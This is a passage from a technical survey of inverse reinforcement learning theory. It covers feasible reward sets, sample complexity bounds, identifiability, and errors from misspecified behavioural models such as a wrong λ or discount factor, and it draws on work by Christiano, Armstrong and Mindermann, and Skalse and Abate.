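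The restriction no longer applies to an action once the observer knows that it leads to different next states from the expert's action. The sub-feasible set then includes reward functions that give this action a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

### Pessimism and inclusion monotonicity

With unlimited data, the observer learns both sets exactly, and the true feasible set lies between them. With finite data, errors in the estimated transition probabilities can put a reward function that doesn't fit the expert in the estimated sub-feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prevent this with pessimism, a technique from offline reinforcement learning that gives no credit to options with too little data. Their algorithm, PIRLO, considers every transition model within a margin of error around the estimate. It keeps a reward function in the smaller set only when there is high confidence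 that the function fits, and removes one from the larger set only when there is high confidence that it doesn't.

This gives a guarantee they call inclusion monotonicity. With probability at least 1 − δ,

estimated sub-feasible set ⊆ true feasible set ⊆ estimated super-feasible set.

An algorithm could meet this requirement without data by returning the empty set and the set of all reward functions. PIRLO must therefore also estimate the actual sub- and super-feasible sets closely. Its bound on the data needed to meet both requirements is larger than the bound for the same method without pessimism.

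The guarantee is useful for checking a reward function that someone has proposed or another algorithm has produced. PIRLO classifies the function as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and Lazzati and colleagues tested this on highway driving data. More recordings of the same two agents reduce the number of undecided cases caused by estimation error, but cannot resolve those that arise because neither agent ever tried a particular action.

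### Partial fit and imperfect demonstrators

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how badly a reward function fits the expert's behavior, rather than classifying it only as fitting or not. The measure is the expert's loss, which is the highest expected total reward possible under that reward function minus the expert's own expected total. A feasible reward function has a loss of zero.

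Even infinitely many offline recordings may not determine the expert's loss. In one example, the expert and the second agent always choose the same action in the starting state, and that action leads to a state with reward 0. Nobody tries the other action, which might lead to the same state or to one with reward 1. The expert's loss is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the recordings are identical. An observer can learn only the smallest and largest losses consistent with the data. For the rewards (−3, 0, 1) in the three-state example, recordings of the expert alone put the loss between 0 and 1, since the untried action might lead straight to C.

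Accepting reward functions whose largest possible loss is below some positive threshold avoids the bitter lesson, but it also admits rewards that don't fit the expert's behavior. In the example, a threshold of 1 would admit both the true rewards and (1, 0, 0), under which an optimal expert would leave B for A.

Demonstrations from less skilled agents can help because these agents enter states that an optimal expert avoids. Kim and colleagues work without an optimal demonstrator and prove that adding suboptimal demonstrations never enlarges their feasible reward set. They also propose an offline algorithm for environments too large to treat state by state.

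## Finitely many demonstrations

Even in the states an expert visits, a finite record gives only an estimate of its policy, and any error in that estimate carries over to the inferred reward. More demonstrations reduce this error, but not the ambiguity that remains even when the policy is fully known.

### Two errors in one reward

For an entropy-regularised expert, the formula for the reward needs a policy and a choice of state values v(s). With finite data, the observer puts an estimated policy π̂ into the same formula. Let w(s) be the difference between the observer's choice of v(s) and the expert's true value function. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, subtracting the true reward from the estimated one gives

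error in r(s,a) = λ · [log π̂(a|s) − log π(a|s)] + [w(s) − γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · w(s')].

The first bracket is estimation error, which tends to zero as the record grows. The second is ambiguity, which has the form of potential shaping. It doesn't contain π̂, so it stays the same however long the observer watches.

Suppose the expert from the two-state example who leaves A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8 has true reward r₂. An observer who sets v to zero in both states is estimating r₀ instead. With λ = 1, the errors are as follows.

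| State and action | Standard error after 100 visits to the state | Standard error after 10,000 visits | Error from setting v to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A, move | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |
| B, stay | 0.05 | 0.005 | −1 |
| B, move | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2 |

The numbers in the last column differ, so adding a constant to the reward cannot remove them. After 10,000 visits the observer has a precise estimate of the wrong reward. Using it, the observer predicts that the expert will choose "move" in A with probability 0.80 after the two actions swap effects. The correct probability is 0.35, and more data only make the wrong prediction more precise.

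### Rare actions

The standard errors in the table come from a formula for the logarithm of an observed frequency. If an action has probability p and the observer has seen n visits to the state, the standard error of log π̂ is approximately

√((1 − p) / (n·p)).

With n = 100 and p = 0.2, this is 0.2. With p = 0.01 it is about 1, but the approximation is poor because the observer expects to see the action only once. The action has a 37 per cent chance of never occurring in 100 visits, in which case the estimated probability is zero and the estimated reward, being its logarithm, is minus infinity. The action has another 37 per cent chance of occurring exactly once, which gives the correct estimate, and an 18 per cent chance of occurring twice, which makes the estimated reward too high by 0.69.

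The observer would need about 460 visits to reduce the chance of never seeing the action to 1 per cent, and about 2,500 to reduce the standard error to 0.2. This problem arises only when the expert chooses at random.

A simple remedy is to assume that every action has at least a minimum probability α. With α = 0.001, an action that never appears in the demonstrations gets log 0.001 = −6.9 instead of minus infinity, which is still well below the true value of −4.6. A higher minimum can cause an error that more data won't correct. With α = 0.05, the estimate can never fall below −3.0, no matter how many demonstrations the observer sees.

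### Estimating one representative reward

A bound on sample complexity needs a target that the complete policy determines, and the true reward usually isn't one. A rule that picks a single reward function from the feasible set provides such a target. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* picks the unique reward function in that set with the smallest average square, where the average weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the expert's long-run behaviour.

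In the example, the expert spends a fifth of its time in A and four fifths in B. The weights are therefore 0.04 for staying in A, 0.16 for moving from A, 0.64 for staying in B and 0.16 for moving from B. Minimising the weighted sum of squares over v(A) and v(B) gives rewards of −1.33, −0.22, 0.33 and −0.78 in the same order. These rewards fit the policy exactly, but they predict "move" in A with probability 0.70 after the swap. The paper calls its choice a "canonical representative" and doesn't claim that it is the expert's own reward.

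This choice has a convenient geometric property. The representative is perpendicular to every potential-shaping term, if we measure length by the same weighted average of squares. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two kinds of error then add up:

(distance from estimate to true reward)² = (distance from estimate to representative)² + (distance from representative to true reward)².

If the true reward is r₂, the last term is 0.51, including a harmless constant of 0.09. The term before it is at most about 2/N after N steps, by the same approximation as in the table. After 1,000 steps, estimation therefore contributes at most about 0.002, while ambiguity contributes 0.51.

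In the paper's procedure, the observer first fits a policy π̂ by penalised maximum likelihood, choosing from a given class the policy that best balances the probability of the recorded actions against a penalty for complexity. The observer then removes the potential-shaping part of λ log π̂, which leaves the representative for the estimated policy.

The guarantee for this procedure assumes that the observer knows λ and γ. The data form one long record, and the expert's behaviour forgets its starting point at a geometric rate, on a time scale of τ steps. Every policy in the class gives each action a probability of at least α, and the class must not be too large. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

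squared distance to the representative ≤ λ² · (log(1/α) + 2) · [Δ + C·τ/N].

Here Δ is the error, including the penalty, of the best policy in the class. It stays positive if no policy in the class matches the expert. C grows with the number of parameters, but only logarithmically with N and 1/δ. The second stage doesn't enlarge the error from the first, because projecting two points perpendicularly onto the same flat surface cannot move them further apart.

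With continuous states, the rate depends on how smoothly the action values vary. Suppose that a state consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, that the action values have smoothness b (roughly, b bounded derivatives) and size at most K, and that they differ between actions by a bounded amount. Up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term of order 1/N, the squared error is then at most of order

K^(2d/(d+2b)) · (λ²·|A|·τ/N)^(2b/(d+2b)),

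where |A| is the number of actions. With b = 1 and d = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data. With d = 10 it takes 64 times as much.

The paper also proves that no estimator can do much better. Its lower bound is the same expression without τ and the logarithmic factors, and it applies when the transition densities lie between two positive constants. The target differs slightly from the upper bound's, because the observer now knows the state values used for shaping and only has to estimate the part of the reward that comes from the policy. The lower bound therefore shows how hard it is to learn the policy well enough, even when there is no ambiguity about the reward.

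The minimum probability α appears only inside a logarithm in these bounds because each action's squared error is weighted by the action's probability. After 100 visits, an action of probability 0.01 has a squared error of about 1 and contributes about 0.01 to the weighted average, while an action of probability 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04 and contributes 0.008. The average error can therefore be small even when the reward estimate for an action the expert seldom takes is very poor. If a change in the environment makes that action attractive, the guarantee gives little assurance that the observer can predict the expert's behaviour well.

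The second stage has so far used the exact transition probabilities. When the observer doesn't know them, the paper replaces them with a finite-dimensional approximation, and its bound multiplies the approximation error by 2γ/(1 − γ). This factor is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 198 for γ = 0.99. An error in the transitions can therefore matter much more than an equally small error in the policy, particularly if the expert is patient (γ close to 1).

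Unknown transitions can also cause a bias that more data don't remove. Kang shows how this happens when an algorithm fits action values by minimising the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, but uses one sampled next state instead of the average over next states. Suppose that an action leads to two states with equal probability, that their values are 0 and 2, and that γ = 0.5. The correct discounted average is 0.5, but each sample gives either 0 or 1. Even the correct action value therefore has an average squared gap of 0.25, so the algorithm favours value functions that vary less between possible next states. With a few states, the observer can avoid this by averaging over repeated visits before squaring, but in a continuous environment the same state may never occur twice. The least-squares paper solves a similar problem by estimating the necessary averages alongside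 the reward and updating them faster.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

The other well-defined target is the feasible set itself, which leaves the choice of a reward for later. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. It requires a distance between sets, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hausdorff distance, which is the smallest number h such that every reward function in either set lies within h of some reward function in the other. The distance between two reward functions is their largest difference over all states, actions and time steps.

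In the two-state example, if an optimal expert moves from A and stays in B, every reward function in the feasible set satisfies r(A,stay) ≤ ½·r(A,move) + ½·r(B,stay). Suppose the observer wrongly estimates that "stay" in A leads to B one time in ten. The weights on r(A,move) and r(B,stay) become 0.55 and 0.45, and the condition for B doesn't change. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, lowering r(A,stay) by at most 0.05 moves any reward function from one set into the other. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is therefore at most 0.05, although each set contains reward functions that differ from one another by far more than 0.05. The distance measures how accurately the observer has estimated the set, and it can be zero even when the set is large.

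Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli assume a generative model, which lets the observer ask about any state, action and time step and receive a sampled next state and the expert's action there. With S states, A actions and H decisions, they prove that an algorithm that brings the Hausdorff distance below ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

(H³·S·A/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

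samples. Spreading the samples evenly over all states, actions and time steps achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains the form of the bound. An error in the estimated transition probabilities changes an inferred reward by the resulting error in the expected value of the next state. Values can be as large as H, so an accuracy of ε takes about H²/ε² samples for each state, action and time step. There are H·S·A of these combinations, which gives H³·S·A/ε². The extra S arises because the feasible set contains reward functions with many different value functions, and estimating the transition probabilities accurately enough for all of them at once takes more samples than for one. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 decisions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 52 million, before any constant factor.

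If an optimal expert's policy is deterministic, almost none of these samples are needed to learn it, since one query per state and time step reveals the expert's action. The rest are needed to learn the environment, including what would happen after actions the expert doesn't take.

A generative model is a strong assumption because real observers can't usually place an agent in any state they like. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) require the observer to reach states by acting in the environment. Their algorithm concentrates on regions where the reward is most uncertain, and in the worst case it matches the sample complexity of active learning with a generative model.

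*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) gives algorithms for recorded data and for active exploration. The number of samples these algorithms need grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so in this sense the inverse problem is not fundamentally harder. But estimating the entire feasible set requires more samples than finding a good policy for one known reward, by the extra factor of S.

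With recorded data, the result depends on which agent collected it. Lazzati and colleagues point out that Zhao and colleagues keep the older definition of the feasible set, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state. When coverage is incomplete, the rewards Zhao and colleagues recover make the expert nearly optimal only if the agent that collected the data behaved sufficiently like the expert. Lazzati and colleagues find this requirement too demanding, because an observer who has seen the expert's actions can always construct at least one reward that makes them optimal. The simplest such reward only restates those actions, so much of the disagreement is about which rewards an algorithm should have to recover.

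An observer who needs only one feasible reward needs less data. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) study an optimal expert whose policy is known to the observer, who must still estimate the environment. With n states and k actions, they show that on the order of n²·log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward function that makes the policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. The result assumes that under some reward function the expert's actions beat the alternatives by a fixed margin, since otherwise a small error in the estimated transitions could make an alternative appear better. They later proved a lower bound of order n·log n, so the bounds differ by about a factor of n. Both bounds are for finding a reward that explains the policy, and many rewards besides the true one would do so.

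### Identifiable rewards that are hard to estimate

These bounds treat ambiguity as fixed and estimation error as reducible with more data. This distinction is less clear when the complete policy barely determines the reward.

This can happen, for example, under the anchor-action assumption. If "stay" has a reward of zero and keeps the expert in A, then v(A) = −λ log π(stay|A)/(1 − γ). With λ = 1, π(stay|A) = 0.2 and 100 visits to A, the estimate of log π(stay|A) has a standard error of about 0.2. The standard error of v(A) is therefore about 0.4 when γ = 0.5 and 20 when γ = 0.99, and this error carries over to the inferred reward for moving from A. The anchor assumption identifies that reward in both cases, but estimating it equally well takes 2,500 times as many visits when γ = 0.99.

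A similar problem affects the rank test for two experts with the same reward. Suppose both experts act in the same environment, where actions have random effects, and the observer estimates the transition probabilities separately from each expert's record. The two estimates will almost certainly differ a little, so the matrix built from them will usually pass the test even though the true matrix fails it.

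Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the exact test with one that leaves a margin for error. The observer computes σ, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the test. The smallest singular value doesn't matter here, because in the true matrix it is always zero, reflecting the freedom to add a constant to the reward. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm (the most by which the difference between them can stretch a vector of length 1), the true environments pass the test provided that

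σ > ε · √(2|A|) · max(γ₁, γ₂).

They also bound ε. With N samples, and with L = log(|S||A|/δ), the error is below

|S| · √(L/(2N)) + 2(|S| + 1)·L/(3N)

for every action with probability above 1 − δ. The required number of samples thus grows as 1/ε², whereas an earlier result that they cite would have required 1/ε⁴.

For the original and swapped versions of the two-state example, σ is 1 and the right-hand side of the test is ε. An accuracy of just under 1 is enough, which the bound guarantees with about 23 samples when δ = 0.05. If the second environment swaps the two actions' effects only 1% of the time, σ falls to about 0.009 and the bound requires about 110,000 samples. The test is only a sufficient condition, so if it fails, the observer may need more data or the reward may not be identifiable.

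*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows with an example that knowing the transition probabilities exactly doesn't remove the problem. Two experts act in separate environments, each with a poor state with reward 0 and a rich state with reward 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is poor with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the poor state raises it to 0.25 + x. The two environments pass the rank test for any positive x.

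Suppose that a learning algorithm returns the exact opposite of the true reward. The first expert has no influence on its environment, so its random choices fit both rewards perfectly. With x = 0.01 and λ = 1, the second expert should take the harmful action with probability 0.498 under the true reward and 0.502 under the opposite one. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to the poor state before this difference was twice the standard error. The mistake becomes obvious in a third environment, where the poor state always leads to the rich one and the agent can choose whether to leave the rich state. An expert with the true reward leaves with probability 0.34, and an agent trained on the opposite reward leaves with probability 0.64.

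Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how much environments differ by angles instead of by a pass-or-fail test. For each environment, there is a set of reward changes that the expert's behaviour cannot reveal. In the two-state example, this set is a single line, apart from constants. The lines for the original and swapped environments are 53 degrees apart, but the line for the environment that differs one time in a hundred is less than half a degree from the original's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that optimising a learned reward loses at most a chosen amount in any environment if the experts' environments are far enough apart in this sense and the experts are close enough to optimal under the learned reward. One expert is enough when the new environment differs only slightly from the old one. Given a method for solving the forward problem, their algorithm takes on the order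 of K²/ε² steps to find, with high probability, a reward under which each of K experts is within ε of optimal.

Villin and colleagues describe both questions with one quantity, the curvature of the expert's optimal total reward in any direction in which the reward might change. This curvature measures how sensitive the expert's policy is to that change. The larger it is, the fewer demonstrations the observer needs. If it is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough, so unidentifiability is the extreme case of high sample complexity.

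In the two-state example, changing the reward from r₀ to r₂ has no effect on the expert in the original environment. After the swap, it changes the log-odds of "move" in A by 2. In the environment that differs one time in a hundred, it changes them by 0.02. The number of visits needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size, so the observer needs roughly 10,000 times as many visits to detect the smaller change.

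Low curvature doesn't always harm predictions. Villin and colleagues measure how much total reward an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. In any of the environments available for demonstrations, this loss falls approximately as 1/n with the number of rounds n, while the error in the reward itself typically falls as 1/√n. The loss falls faster because, near the best policy, small errors reduce the total reward by an amount proportional to their square. Errors in low-curvature directions also have little effect, because they barely change the expert's policy in these environments and so barely change the new agent's policy.

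The 1/n guarantee applies only after a warm-up in which the observer cycles through the environments. The bound on the length of this warm-up also depends on curvature, as it is inversely proportional to the information in the least-informed direction. Villin and colleagues consider this bound conservative, and their method performed well in experiments after a much shorter warm-up. For environments outside the available set, the same rate holds only up to a bias that further demonstrations cannot remove.

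### Nearly identical policies

Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the policy always leads to a small error in the reward. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the environment identically, and 1 if one is the negative of the other. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its distance from any other.

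Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model g a δ-perturbation of the assumed model f if g differs from f but, for every reward, the two models' policies are at most δ apart. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if interpreting the policies of any such g as though they came from f leads to a reward error of at most ε. The definition considers only perturbed models whose policies f could also have produced. It covers experts who deviate slightly from the assumed model, and Skalse and Abate also apply it to observers who estimate the policy from samples.

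Their Theorem 71 states that f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if, for all reward functions r₁ and r₂,

distance(r₁, r₂) > ε implies distance(f(r₁), f(r₂)) > δ.

In other words, very different rewards must produce noticeably different policies. By Theorem 72, no continuous behavioural model has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The theorem uses the reward distance described above and holds for any distance between policies that becomes small whenever the Euclidean distance does. Both the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised models are continuous.

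The reason is that tiny rewards barely change the expert's behaviour. In the two-state example, an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 and rewards (R(A), R(B)) = (0, 0.01) moves from A with probability 0.501. With rewards (0, −0.01), the probability is 0.499. These reward functions rank policies in opposite ways, so their distance is 1, but about 160,000 visits to A would be needed to make the difference in behaviour twice the standard error. Dividing both reward functions by ten would require a hundred times as many visits.

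This doesn't contradict the positive results on identifiability or estimation. For any one expert whose reward isn't constant, a long enough record shows which state the expert prefers. The theorem implies that no single length is enough for every possible expert. The least-squares bound avoids the problem by measuring absolute error, under which (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) are almost the same reward. Absolute error is a reasonable measure for predicting an expert who will keep choosing almost at random. It is less suitable if someone uses the reward to train an agent that maximises it without randomising, because the agent would settle in B under one estimate and in A under the other.

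Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. They suggest excluding such rewards, for instance by requiring a minimum size. The minimum would have to apply to the part of the reward that affects behaviour. The rewards (5, 5.01) and (5.01, 5) are both large, but they differ from tiny rewards only by a constant, so they are just as hard to distinguish.

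## An unknown link between reward and behaviour

Every inference so far has relied on a behavioural model that the observer knew to be correct, such as perfect optimality or the softmax rule. Without such a model, even the complete policy does not rule out any reward function.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this situation in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on how an AI system could learn what people want. He grants the observer unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" in that data and computation are unlimited, but Christiano considers it wide open.

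An AI system can match the person's performance by copying the table, but to do better than the person, it must sometimes choose different actions. An error model specifies when, by separating the actions that reflect what the person wants from those that are mistakes. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair."

Suppose a person in the two-state example leaves A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. An observer who assumes the softmax rule with λ = 1 concludes that leaving A is worth 1.39 more than staying. Another observer, who assumes that the person presses a random button two times in five and otherwise takes the best action, concludes only that leaving is better by some unknown amount. Both models reproduce these probabilities exactly, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

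Christiano makes the same point about machine learning in general. Its usual standard, that more accurate models are better, doesn't show which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. He also doubts that human decisions are rational choices with some noise added, since they come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, but the observer isn't looking for that. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doesn't expect them to work for designing a city.

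This is an argument that the problem is hard, and it leaves open whether a clever enough observer could solve it from the table alone.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's complete policy is not enough on its own to infer its reward function. The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, that the policy is deterministic, and that rewards r(s,a) lie between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann call a behavioural model a planner. A planner is a function p that turns any reward function R into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

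According to their Theorem 1, every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. The table shows four compatible pairs for an expert who always moves from A and always stays in B. The last column describes what an assistant would do if it assumed the reward function was correct and tried to maximise it for the expert.

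| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 | Take the expert to B |
| Minimises the discounted total | R(A) = 0, R(B) = −1 | Take the expert to A |
| Always returns the observed policy | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for the expert's own actions, 0 for others | Copy the expert |

The first two pairs are the most troubling. An agent that maximises r and one that minimises −r behave identically in every environment, so observing the expert in more environments does not help distinguish them. The methods that combine several environments all assume the expert is trying to obtain reward rather than avoid it.

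The potential harm is also large. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal.

### A preference for simple explanations

Some of these planners look contrived, and the usual way to dismiss contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They then argue as follows.

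A short program can apply a planner to a reward function to get the policy, so a compatible pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can also turn the policy into the planner that always returns it, or into the reward function that gives 1 for the expert's own actions. The degenerate pairs in the last two rows of the table are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Changing (p, R) into the pair with the opposite planner and the opposite reward function takes only two minus signs, so those two pairs also have similar complexity.

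The result depends on the programming language. In a language that represents the true pair by a single symbol, that pair would be by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which none of these conversions adds more than a small constant c to the program's length. They also consider measures that count both running time and length, and find that the planner that ignores its reward function still scores well on them.

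They only conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that such a pair has to quantify every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from biases.

This evidence is weaker than the proof. If people's brains compute their choices from something like a planner and a reward, the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the same program. In the paper's reviews, published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer called a similar assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, but found the authors'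 later explanation convincing.

Explanations of "comparable complexity" may also differ in ways that matter. A common way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for each additional bit of program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the maximiser is about a thousand times more probable than the minimiser. But this advantage depends on the programming language. The minimiser would be the shorter program in a language whose basic operation is minimising, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either language.

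### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot provide. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

Even a weak assumption about the link between reward and behaviour can exclude many explanations. In the two-state example, assuming that the expert earns more reward than an agent who acts at random excludes the minimiser, who earns less, and the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all agents earn the same. It doesn't exclude the reward function that only restates the expert's actions.

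*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many assumptions an algorithm would need to separate people's preferences from their biases and beliefs. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as a case of anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence a judgement) marked as a bias. The algorithm learns from them roughly what a preference is, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Anchoring, for example, may resemble a taste for certain products more than it resembles hindsight bias. The algorithm then makes large mistakes wherever it lacks labels, and it can't use the psychology papers to correct them, because understanding the papers requires knowing what a preference is. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario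 is closer to the truth.

The observer could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better than hers. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculations differ. An observer who could inspect her calculations, and knew what each part represented, might be able to tell which goal she has. Working out what the parts represent is itself a difficult problem in a human brain.

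### Choosing a model that may be wrong

Most algorithms avoid the problem by assuming a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate argue that any such model of people will be misspecified, meaning that it differs from the rule that produces human behaviour. They therefore ask how far the model can differ from this rule before the observer draws false conclusions about the reward.

Suppose the observer assumes the model f, but the expert follows the model g. The expert's reward function is r, so the observer sees the policy g(r) and looks for a reward function r' with f(r') = g(r). If no such r' exists, the observer learns that the assumed model is wrong. If at least one exists, the mistake is harmless only when every such r' serves the observer's purpose as well as r would, for instance by having the same optimal policies as r.

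*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann-rational model: the observer infers the right optimal policies if and only if the expert takes optimal actions most often. Under this model, higher-value actions are more frequent, so the observer always concludes that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. This conclusion is correct when the expert takes the best action most often, regardless of the rest of its behaviour.

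The person who presses a random button two times in five meets this condition. The observer would correctly infer that moving from A is better, but would misjudge by how much. An expert with a systematic bias, who usually makes the same mistake in the same state, doesn't meet the condition.

Even an entropy-regularised expert can choose a suboptimal action more often than the optimal one. Suppose that such an expert has λ = 1, stays in A with probability 0.55 and stays in B with probability 0.99. One reward function that fits is the logarithm of each action's probability, which gives −0.60 for staying in A, −0.80 for moving from A, −0.01 for staying in B and −4.61 for moving from B. An agent that maximises this reward without valuing randomness should move from A, because its total discounted reward is −0.81 if it moves to B and stays there, but −1.20 if it stays in A forever. The expert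 stays in A slightly more often than it moves because it values randomness, and randomising loses little reward in A but much more in B. An observer who mistakes it for a Boltzmann-rational expert would conclude that staying in A is optimal.

Researchers can reduce such errors by building known human biases into the model. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. These results are more encouraging than the worst cases in the theory, such as those where a tiny change to the policy can reverse the inferred reward.

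### A wrong λ

An observer may know that the expert is entropy-regularised but be wrong about λ. In Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward, doubling λ doubles the term λ log π(a|s). Since the observer can choose any v, doubling v as well doubles the entire reward function. An observer who believes λ is twice its true value therefore gets the correct feasible reward set with every reward multiplied by two. For the policy with probabilities of 0.8, if this observer also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, they infer R(B) − R(A) = 5.55 instead of 2.77.

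This error doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. It also doesn't affect predictions of how the same expert would behave elsewhere if the observer keeps using the same wrong λ, because the softmax probabilities depend only on the ratio of reward to λ.

The error matters when the observer combines the inferred reward with one on a known scale. Suppose someone charges the expert 1 for moving from A, on one occasion only. The advantage of moving then falls from 1.39 to 0.39, so the expert moves with probability 0.60. An observer who assumes λ = 2 believes the advantage falls from 2.77 to 1.77 and predicts a probability of 0.71. Predicting how people would respond to a tax is a problem of this kind.

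The value of λ also matters when the observer combines two experts with different values of λ. Suppose that both have the reward function r₂ from the earlier examples, and that the second acts after the two actions have swapped effects. If the second expert has λ = 2, it chooses "move" with probability 0.42 in A and 0.58 in B, instead of 0.35 and 0.65. An observer who assumes λ = 1 for both experts finds that B is worth 1.69 more than A, instead of 2. The observer can't detect this mistake from the two policies, because the equations still have a solution.

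### A wrong discount factor

A wrong discount factor can be much more damaging. Suppose the expert with probabilities of 0.8 has γ = 0.5, but the observer assumes γ = 0.9. The formula still gives a reward function for every choice of v, so the observer doesn't notice the error. With v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 4, the result is as follows.

| State and action | Inferred reward | Best action if γ = 0.9 | Best action if γ = 0.5 |
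|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.61 | | Yes |
| A, move | −3.82 | Yes | |
| B, stay | 0.18 | Yes | |
| B, move | 2.39 | | Yes |

An agent given this reward function and the expert's true discount factor stays in A and leaves B, the opposite of what the expert usually does. This couldn't happen if the reward function had been inferred with the correct discount factor, because every feasible reward function would then rank policies in the original environment the same way.

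The reversal occurs because potential shaping cancels only for the discount factor the observer used. The inferred reward subtracts 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for entering B and adds 4 one step later. An agent with γ = 0.9 values that later reward at 3.6, so the two amounts cancel, but an agent with γ = 0.5 values it at only 2, so entering B looks 1.6 worse.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state prevents the reversal in this example. The observer would then infer that R(B) exceeds R(A) by 1.54 instead of 2.77, which is too small but has the right sign. In larger environments, this restriction may not be enough. Suppose an optimal expert with γ = 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now rather than a reward of 3 two steps later, which it values at 0.75. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the later reward is at most 1.23, because an expert with that discount factor would have waited for anything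 larger.

There may be no correct value of γ for people. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so a one-day delay matters more if it starts today than if it starts in a year. Evans and colleagues (2016) built an approximation of this pattern into inverse reinforcement learning.

### Learning the behavioural model from known rewards

Researchers can try to learn a behavioural model, rather than assume one, from people whose rewards they already know. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the known rewards provide information beyond the observed behaviour. If an expert with the known rewards R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1 moves from A to B and stays there, the expert isn't a minimiser. Researchers then have to assume that the same expert, or others like it, will follow the same model when the reward is unknown.

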